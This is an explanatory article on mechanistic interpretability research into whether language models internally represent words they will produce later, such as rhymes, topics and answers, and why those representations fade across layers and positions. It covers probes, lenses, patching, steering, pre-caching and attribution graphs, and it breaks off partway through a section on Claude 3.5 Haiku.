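# Why representations of a future output can appear inside a neural network and then fade

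## What does it mean for a model to represent an output it has not yet produced?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it performs a long computation on vectors of numbers, and those vectors can carry information about words it will produce only several tokens later. Researchers have found such information ahead of rhymes in verse and answers to questions, and comparable information about future moves in the internal vectors of chess networks. Often the information is present at some stages of the computation and undetectable at others. The study of these vectors is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations.

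### A grid of layers and positions

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give models the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." If each word is one token, "night" is the eighth token after the line break, and we can ask what information the network holds about that word while it is still producing "and hoped that dawn".

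A transformer assigns each token a position and runs every position through the same stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80. The network holds a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer and position (5,120 numbers in Qwen3-32B). These hidden states form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

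The hidden states in one column are successive values of a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. Write $h_{\ell,i}$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at position $i$. Apart from a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

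$$h'_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,i})$$

$$h_{\ell,i} = h'_{\ell,i} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,i})$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Only attention brings in information from other positions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the residual stream at the bottom of a column holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top, a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick a token and appends it to the text, and a new column begins.

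Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $A_{i,j}$, which depends on how well a "query" vector computed at $i$ matches a "key" vector computed at $j$. It then adds to the residual stream at $i$ the vector

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, W_V\, h_{\ell-1,j}$$

The attention weights determine where the head reads, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. For instance, a head could pick out "fright" because the word ends a line of verse, and copy only its sound.

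Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens cannot change the hidden states at "fright". Those states stay available to every later position for as long as the text remains within the model's context, but each layer can read only what the layer directly below it left there. Layer 30 at a later position reads the output of layer 29 at "fright", not that of layer 50. If the hidden states at "fright" carry the rhyme only up to layer 30, heads in layer 40 cannot read it from there at any later position. Information that first appears at layer 50 of the line break can reach the lower layers at later positions only by affecting a token that the model outputs.

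A plan that is absent from the current position may thus still be retrievable. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) gave GPT-2 a text that first explains what people mean when they say "plasma" and then begins another sentence with "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. But in a readout of the intermediate hidden states at that position, "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers, so someone inspecting only the middle layers there would have seen little sign of it. At the word's first occurrence, the hidden states preserved it unusually well through the layers. nostalgebraist interpreted this as the network keeping a representation of the rare word and retrieving it only at the end.

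### Two kinds of fading

Each cell in the grid below shows how well one might read the couplet's coming rhyme from the corresponding hidden state. The values are illustrative, but the first column follows Ma and Rui's measurements at the rhyme word, where the signal peaks early and declines in later layers.

| | fright | line break | and | hoped | … | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last layers** | faint | faint | – | – | – | clear |
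| **Middle layers** | clear | clear | – | – | – | faint |
| **First layers** | clear | – | – | – | – | – |

The signal fades across layers going up the column above "fright", which is a single position. It also fades across positions going right along the middle row, as the text grows. It has to return at "the", because the network computes its prediction of "night" from the top cell of the column above "the".

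Fading across layers is different from fading across positions. The residual stream is a sum, so information stays in it unless a later layer actively deletes it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this by reading something in and writing out its negative. A signal may also seem to vanish because later layers have put it in a form that the researcher's method cannot read. Fading across positions requires no deletion. The residual stream at "hoped" starts from the token "hoped", and it will contain the rhyme only if an attention head has copied it there. The original remains at its earlier position, where attention heads at later positions can still copy it. If the rhyme instead fades across layers at that earlier position, heads in the upper layers can no longer copy it from there, though heads in the lower layers still can.

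A transient encoding is present at only a few layers or positions before the output it concerns. A persistent encoding stays present across many positions until that output, or throughout a text. The rhyme in the sketch is transient by this definition, even though the network could recover it from the first column at any point in the second line. In a chess network, the positions are squares on the board rather than places in a growing text, so the relevant fading happens across layers.

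### Reading a hidden state

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a hidden state. Ma and Rui use linear probes of the form

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For every layer and position under study, the researchers fit a separate probe on 1,000 couplets, adjusting $W$ and $b$ to maximize the probability it gives to the word that ends the second line. They then test each probe on 200 new couplets.

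High accuracy on the unseen couplets means that a linear map can extract the information from the hidden state. A more flexible probe, with layers of its own, may compute the answer itself from incidental clues, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the hidden state contains the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one safeguard, a control task in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did, so the linear probes had missed structure that was there.

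A probe can also predict a future output from words already in the text. The hidden state at "fright" contains the word "fright", and couplets that contain "fright" often end in "night". Because a probe can learn that correspondence, we would expect high accuracy at the rhyme word whether or not the network has prepared anything.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's final output step to an intermediate hidden state, $W_U h_{\ell,i}$, and so gives the tokens that the model would favour if the computation stopped at that layer. When nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the later layers gradually converged on the final prediction. The method works to the extent that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one. nostalgebraist points out that a network could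 rotate its vectors at every layer, perform exactly the same computation, and be unreadable through the lens. An empty readout may reflect this kind of mismatch. The lens also targets the next token, while "night" is eight tokens away from the line break. (The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores which words a hidden state disposes the model to say now or later, averaged over many contexts.)

A different approach starts from features. A feature is a direction in a hidden state that stands for one interpretable concept, and researchers find features with an auxiliary model such as a transcoder, which imitates one of the network's MLPs. The transcoder takes the MLP's input $h$ and computes a long vector

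$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

in which nearly all entries are zero. From $z$ it reconstructs the MLP's output as $W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply to the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 entries each. Every entry is a candidate feature, and a researcher labels it by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose scores it raises.

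Unlike probes, features don't require researchers to specify a concept beforehand. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and it may lack a feature for something the network represents. In a counting task, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the answer "1" more often than for larger numbers, but could not tell whether the difference came from the network or the transcoder.

### Changing a hidden state

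Probes and lenses leave the network alone, so they cannot establish what a hidden state does. For that, researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the model on two texts, take a hidden state from one run, put it in the same place in the other, and let the computation continue. The effect is the change in some measure $M$ of the output:

$$M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with the replaced hidden state})$$

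Ma and Rui paired the "fright" line with a version that ends in "fear". When they replaced the hidden state at "fright" with the one from "fear", the model could continue with "and hoped that someone would appear". They made this patch at layer 1, where the hidden state represents little more than the word itself, so it shows only that the model's rhyme depends on the last word of the line. A patch is better evidence of preparation when it works at the line break or another position that does not contain the rhyme word.

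Patching replaces an entire vector, so a positive result does not show which part of the contents mattered. The result can also be negative even when the information matters, because the network may keep the same information in several places and the unpatched copies can preserve the output.

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to a hidden state instead of replacing it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

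Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average hidden state over one group of prompts minus the average over another. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) build such directions for pairs of rhymes and add them with a strength of 1.5 at a single position near the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

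If adding a direction reliably produces the expected change, the network can respond to that direction, but it may not rely on it when nobody intervenes. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through pathways the researcher did not intend, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another. Ma and Rui likewise caution that the line-break state they patched might influence the output only when someone inserts it artificially.

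### Encoded and used

Information is encoded if a researcher can decode it from a hidden state, and used if altering it changes the output. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

Suppose this model works by adding two to the latest number. A probe on the hidden state at "2" will predict with perfect accuracy that "6" is coming two numbers later. The hidden state contains "2", "6" always follows two places on, and the probe learns the correspondence. Yet when the time comes to print "6", the model computes it from "4". A researcher could keep the text "0, 2, 4" fixed and alter the hidden state at "2", and "6" would come out all the same. So "6" is encoded at "2" and has no use there. (Keeping the text fixed matters. If the researcher instead swapped in the hidden state for "10" and let the model run on, it would print 12 and then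 14, and the second number would differ only because the first, visible one did.)

The same gap appears in real networks. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that early work with probes largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests this assumption on image transformers that count objects and finds mismatches in both directions. In the middle layers, hidden states at the objects influenced the predicted count, although a probe could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe decoded the count accurately, but changing those hidden states had no effect on the prediction. The depth limit on attention probably explains this, since by then the heads no longer seem to carry the count from the objects to the position that produces the answer.

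Probes can find information that the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks hidden states down into features and ranks them in two ways: by how closely they align with a probe, and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer substantially more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. A probe's direction can evidently mix information the model uses with information it doesn't, and the probe's accuracy does not show how much of each it contains.

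In the experiment closest to this report's subject, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on Llama-3 8B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced that token's hidden states at all layers with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal usually stayed the same.

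The intervention had a fair chance of working, since later positions that read the patched column received the new values. But those positions could also read the rest of the original prompt. A model that chooses the animal late, from the story itself, would produce this result, and the probe would still succeed because the story makes some animals more likely than others. This seems the most natural explanation, though the patch would also fail if the choice were spread over many positions of the prompt.

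### Forward and backward planning

In this literature, forward planning occurs when an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. Hanna and Ameisen add that the word must lie beyond the next token, since otherwise every prediction would qualify. Backward planning occurs when the representation also shapes the preceding words so that the later word will fit. Neither definition requires the model to weigh and reject options, although the word "planning" suggests such deliberation.

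Their example of meeting the first condition but not the second is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as early as the position of "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But it would produce "is" either way, so the plan doesn't affect the word in between. In contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continues with "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word the model has not yet produced. Hanna and Ameisen found features that meet both conditions in Qwen-3 14B, the largest model they analysed this way, where features for "accountant" raised the probability of "an".

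Maar and colleagues define forward planning slightly differently, as the creation of representations, at earlier positions, that encode properties of a later word. They require these representations to cause the word only when they define *successful* planning. Under the looser definition, a rhyme that a probe can decode at the line break might count as forward planning even if the network never uses it. The causal requirement excludes that case, as well as the model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6. They also call planning implicit when it occurs in hidden states and explicit when the model writes out its plan, as in a chain of thought.

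On either account, the steered couplet about the bird is a candidate for backward planning, because the intervention changed more than the rhyme. It also replaced "Where true joy will" with "bathed in a golden", which leads naturally to "light". The distances are short, since the plan for "accountant" has to last through only one article and the plan for "night" would have to last through seven words.

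## How much about later words can be read from one hidden state, and why is it there?

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The column above "in" produces "New". Pal and colleagues asked whether a single hidden state in that column also contains "York", which the model computes in the next column.

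They compared three ways of reading it. The first is a linear map $f$, which they trained to turn the hidden state at position $i$ into the one that the model will hold in its last layer, $L$, a few positions later:

$$f(h_{\ell,i}) \approx h_{L,i+n}$$

With $n=1$, the target is the hidden state from which the model predicts "York", and the model's own output step converts the estimate into a word. (A variant that maps straight to scores for the whole vocabulary does about as well.)

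In the second method, Pal and colleagues copy the hidden state at "in" into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. If it writes "New York City", the copied state must have carried that information. The third method replaces the generic prompt with a learned one, made of ten vectors that correspond to no actual words. The researchers train these vectors so that the model's output after the copied state is inserted matches its output in the original text.

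They tested all three methods on 1,000 places in the Pile, a large collection of text. The learned prompt did best at layer 14, where it recovered the second token ahead in just over 48% of cases, compared with about 25% for the linear maps and about 20% for the generic prompts. A baseline that uses only counts of word pairs got 20.1%.

Accuracy falls slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, the learned prompt recovered 44% of tokens two positions ahead, 42% three ahead and 37% four ahead. But the transplant methods also use the correct preceding words. To test for "City", Pal and colleagues supply "New York" as text after the transplanted hidden state, and a language model can often complete "New York" on its own. The linear maps don't use this text, and they beat the word-pair baseline by only about five percentage points. So the 48% shows how much the model can reconstruct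 from one hidden state with the help of its later layers and the correct preceding words, and a linear readout can recover much less.

The test cases were also fairly easy. Pal and colleagues kept only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the learned prompt's accuracy rose from 26% where the model's confidence in that token was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. The signal seems to disappear at longer distances. Ma and Rui found that, in ordinary text, linear probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

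The pattern is clearer across layers, where accuracy for the second token ahead peaks in the middle layers and then declines, while accuracy for the next token peaks at the last layer. At the token "in", "York" is thus easiest to read from the middle layers and "New" from the last. We would expect this if the upper layers devote the hidden state to the word the model is about to output.

### Length, topic and answers

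A hidden state that does not identify the eighth word ahead may still contain a good deal about the text as a whole. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a model's response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning
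- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether it takes the right side on a factual claim

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer.

The table gives the results for length as rank correlations between predicted and actual token counts, where 1 means the probe ranks all the responses correctly. For the last two columns, Dong and colleagues tested the probes on prompts from a different dataset.

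| | Fine-tuned | Base | Fine-tuned, new dataset | Base, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| **Qwen2-7B** | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The correlations for fine-tuned models are high, but the length of a response depends a lot on the question. Almost any model would answer "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" with several paragraphs. A probe that recognizes such questions could predict the length even if the model had not yet determined it, and the drop in performance on a new dataset suggests that the probes rely partly on such clues. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their answers, the base models' estimates were close to useless and the fine-tuned models' were only slightly better. The models may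 be unable to report what their hidden states contain, or the probes may have learned from their training examples to predict length from the question better than the models can.

The properties also differ in where they appear. Length and the number of steps are easiest to read in the middle layers and partly fade in the last ones. The animal and the chosen option are easiest to read in later layers, and the correctness of an answer is about equally readable in all but the first few layers.

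Dong and colleagues tracked how well their probes predicted two properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, over the course of the response. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model begins with an overview of its response, then concentrates on local wording, and that by the end the accumulated text makes the outcome clear.

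The dip may come from the probes' training data, which included hidden states from the ends of prompts and from responses cut off several tokens before the animal or the answer appears. The probes therefore seem to have learned mostly from these two places, and we'd expect them to do worse in between even if the information were still there in a slightly different form. A real dip would be a clear case of fading across positions, but it would not mean that the model had lost the information, because later positions can still attend to the end of the prompt.

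In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read the whole next paragraph from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, taken at all layers at the token that separates two paragraphs. One method inserts these states into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model write. The other trains a linear map from the states to a vector that represents the next paragraph in SONAR, a separate model that compresses texts into vectors and restores them. SONAR's decoder then turns the predicted vector into text.

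They compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written. In the table below, similarity is the cosine similarity of text embeddings, and the other two columns are a language model's judgments.

| What the reader has | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Some shared supporting detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty prompt** | 0.20 | 4% | |
| **Column, by transplant** | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
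| **Column, by linear map** | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| **First five tokens of the paragraph** | 0.50 | | 17% |
| **All the preceding text** | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

By these measures, one column is about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. The linear map usually recovers the subject but almost never the details, while the transplant is erratic but sometimes recovers the details too. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to read an outline of the entire response from the newline after the prompt, the subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, and even minimal details matched in only 24%.

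They also looked at when the next topic appears in Gemma-2-9B by transplanting columns from up to ten tokens on either side of a paragraph break and comparing the resulting text with the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it, and they call the model "relatively myopic".

We should be careful with this result. A column from the middle of a sentence will naturally lead the model to finish that sentence, so the method could miss information about the next paragraph that is present but not yet due. Moreover, the model may have had the second topic within reach all along. In a related experiment, the prompt asks for 50 words about cleaning a house and then 50 words about monster trucks. With a prompt like that, attention heads can fetch "monster trucks" from the prompt whenever the model needs it, and the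 paragraph break may simply be the first position that does. (That experiment also located the information by depth. The researchers combined the lower layers of one column with the upper layers of another, and found that layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence on which topic the model wrote about.)

How far ahead a model looks also depends on what its task demands. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on different tasks and measured how much the computation before the first output token has in common with the computation behind later ones. Their method compresses all the hidden states over the prompt, except those in the last layer, into a single code $A$ from a finite list. It compresses the last-layer hidden state behind a later output token into another code, $B$. Counting how often the codes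 occur together gives their mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing one code does not help predict the other. Because the compression discards information, only comparisons within a task are meaningful.

One task was to continue strings from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine the next token. The mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another task, the prompt listed the connections between a graph's nodes in random order, and the model had to print a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths of four nodes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. On paths of six nodes, the information stayed high along the path instead of steadily declining.

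A longer horizon makes sense here, since choosing a good first step depends on where it leads. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal, as a person might. Mutual information alone would not establish this, because a code that merely recorded the connections would also help to predict the nodes on the path. In a further test, they used graphs that each contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When the model solved a four-node problem, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model did not print as about the decoy. For six-node problems the ratio was 1.45. The computation over the prompt seems to separate paths that reach the goal from paths that don't, at least when the paths are short.

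### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Pretraining scores a language model only on the next token at each position, so it is not obvious why a hidden state should contain anything about tokens beyond that one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes something for the current prediction that also happens to help later.

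For example, a model may be pre-caching if it computes "night" at the line break of a couplet, where it only has to predict "and". By contrast, a model given "Madison Square Garden is located in" has to identify New York City to predict "New". The same information also helps predict "York", so we would expect to find "York" in the hidden state even if the model computed nothing specifically for that later word.

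Pre-caching is possible because of how training adjusts the weights. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to keep track of each use. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is then a sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_i \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

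The first part improves each position's computation for its own prediction. The second part improves the computation at position $i$ for predictions at later positions $j$. It exists because later positions attend to the hidden states at $i$, so a better hidden state at $i$ can reduce the loss at $j$. Wu and colleagues identify the second part as the training signal that encourages pre-caching.

*Myopic training* removes the incentive to pre-cache. Each position can still attend to earlier ones, and the model still incurs a loss at each position. Training traces each loss back through the network to determine which weights to change, but the trace from position $j$ stops when it reaches a hidden state at an earlier position. The model therefore still learns to use earlier hidden states at position $j$, so it can follow breadcrumbs, but it isn't trained to compute those states in ways that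 help position $j$. The *myopia gap*, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that rewards it. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

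The model repeats the current number if the switch is off, and needs the sines of the previous ten numbers if it is on. The models have only two layers. An efficient solution is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer at position $n$, even though it isn't useful there, and collect ten of these sines at later positions in the second layer. Otherwise, the second layer has to gather ten raw numbers and compute all the sines at once.

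The ordinary models learned to compute sines for later use. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the hidden state after the first layer, and the probes could not have computed it from $x_n$ themselves, because the two are almost uncorrelated. Depending on $p$, the loss (divided by $p$) was between 0.003 and 0.096 for the ordinary models and between 0.97 and 1.26 for the myopic ones. A model that always outputs zero would get 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even with $p = 0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that a given sine will not be used at any of the next ten positions. So a transformer can learn to store information that it will probably never use, if storing it has little downside.

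In language, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28, myopic training reached 3.40, and a version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. By these figures, the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of context. Pre-caching also seemed to worsen the ordinary model's next-token predictions very little. Wu and colleagues trained a second model purely to predict the next token, while letting it read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states, and it reached 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward.

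In the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size from the 70-million model upwards, and Wu and colleagues consider pre-caching no longer negligible in the largest. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because they started from models that had already undergone ordinary training and continued training them with either method, so part of the gap could come from adapting to a new training rule. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation. The trend still matters for present-day models, which are far larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

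A third possible explanation is what *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned because it helps predict the next token in some places may also run in places where it doesn't. A feature with no use for the next token therefore isn't necessarily there to help predict later ones. To rule out circuit sharing, the paper combines myopic training with separate weights for the positions before and after a chosen point, so that nothing later in the text can influence the earlier weights.

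### How long the information should last

How long an encoding lasts may depend on which of these explanations applies. Wu and colleagues did not measure this, so it is an inference from how training works.

A breadcrumb is present because it helps to predict the next token. Once the text has moved on, the next prediction usually depends on other information, and training does not reward copying the old information into new columns. Breadcrumbs should therefore fade across positions, except where the same information stays useful. For example, the language of a text helps to predict nearly every word, so we expect to find it in nearly every column.

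Pre-cached information has to last only until a later position reads it, and it can stay at the position where the model first stored it. In the sine task, the positions between $n$ and the one that uses $\sin(10x_n)$ don't need a copy of the value, because attention reaches back to position $n$ directly. If a language model stored a rhyme in this way, someone who inspected only the hidden states at the current position might see the rhyme when the model stores it and again when the model retrieves it, but not in between. Within the position where it is stored, the information also has to survive only up to the layers from which attention heads read it.

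But information can remain in a hidden state after the model no longer needs it. In the sine task, the last hidden state still contained $\sin(10x_n)$ and many of the raw inputs, although the output at that position did not depend on them. These values were left over from earlier layers, and only the output step ignored them.

Competition for space could displace such leftover information, because a hidden state has to serve both the current prediction and later positions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) starts from this conflict and proposes an architecture that does the two jobs in different places. In that design, the signal from later losses produces a persistent state that the model relies on when it generates text. The peak in the middle layers of GPT-J also fits competition, but the upper layers could equally be changing the form of the information.

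### Whether a readable future word is a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning a paragraph if someone can decode information about that paragraph before the model writes it. They acknowledge that someone using a powerful probe might infer a plan that isn't there. The model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 shows that even with a simple probe, someone can mistake a clue for a plan.

Dong and colleagues give another example. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in the language they are asked in, English or French, a probe could predict whether the answer will come from "yes" and "no" or from "oui" and "non" just by detecting the language. To block such shortcuts, they had the models write an explanation before choosing an option, so that the first token does not reveal the answer, but this does not remove clues in the question itself. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the encodings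 influence the output. In a later patching experiment on stories with animals, Hanna and Ameisen used the same kind of prompt and found that the encoding had hardly any effect. Mutual information avoids the extra capacity of a trained probe, but it is also a measure of association, so it can't show whether the encodings influence the output either.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a stricter test. They use features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later word only if its direction favours that word under the logit lens and subtracting the direction at an earlier position has certain effects. The subtraction must change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the planned word, and remove the planned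 word from the output. If a feature favours the word but affects the output only at the position just before it, they call this improvisation.

Because the words in between have to change, this is closer to a test for backward planning than for forward planning.

Nainani and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions. The features that favoured "habit" began to matter only when the model was about to write it, and the model seems to have combined cues about sound and meaning at the last moment.

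The results on programming problems were mixed, and the model switched between planning and improvisation even from one token to the next. In one problem it had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before the first word of code, a feature in layer 17 promoted "sort", and the model then wrote code that sorts the digits. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the program began with "max_num =" instead, did no sorting and failed its tests.

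This looks like a real plan, though a short one. Another of their examples is less convincing. They trace the plan for the "2" in the factor $(n+2)$, in a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions, more than 150 tokens earlier. A hidden state in the first layer mostly reflects the word itself, so it is hard to see how it could contain a plan for one term of a formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect program. But this may have happened because the suppression disrupted how the model interpreted the task, in which case the feature would pass the test without any plan for "2". A positive result is therefore more persuasive when the feature is in the middle layers and close to the start of the answer.

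### Predicting given text and writing one's own

Pretraining gives a further reason to separate a forecast from a plan, because the model does not choose the words it reads next. If the training text is a couplet that ends in "night", and the model's hidden state at the line break favours "light", the text still continues towards "night". The model predicts better if it keeps both candidates open and revises its expectations as the words arrive than if it sticks to "light". Pretraining therefore rewards good forecasts of someone else's text. The gradient from later losses flows back through hidden states, but never through a choice of words by the model.

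A forecast can nevertheless behave like a plan when the model generates its own text. The poet presumably chose "dawn" with "night" in mind, so a model that anticipates "night" will be better at predicting "dawn". When the same model generates a poem, the same computation will steer the line towards the rhyme. Here, anticipating the rhyme helps predict the current token, so backward planning could in principle arise from breadcrumbs, without pre-caching.

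Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, which changes what training favors. The model writes a complete response and receives a reward for it, so training reinforces early words that make a good ending possible. It can also reinforce settling on an ending and keeping to it. We might therefore expect models fine-tuned this way to encode what they are going to write more strongly or for longer.

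The available comparisons support this only indirectly. In Dong and colleagues' table, response length is much easier to predict from the hidden states of fine-tuned models than from those of base models. The difference is smaller and less consistent for the number of reasoning steps, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 for fine-tuned models and 0.63 to 0.84 for base models. The base models also worked from different prompts, which had to include sample answers, and fine-tuning may make responses easier to predict simply by making them more regular.

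Nainani and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on problems that the fine-tuned version could solve. The base model also solved the problems that required only improvisation, but it did worse on those that involved planning. Because it still showed some planning, they conclude that fine-tuning refines an ability that pretraining had already produced. Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning from a model's own output, because instruction tuning often includes training on text written by people or other models.

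## Why did the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku show up only at the line break?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this couplet to find out when the model settles on "rabbit". The model might write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as Gemma-2-2B seems to do with the same opening, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

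The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. These features were active at no other position, even though "rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, says the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan. They had predicted parallel paths for meaning and sound that would meet at the last word.

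### How an attribution graph is built

The evidence comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output token and their effects on each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. It differs from an ordinary transcoder in that each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

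$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a_k$$

A function called JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

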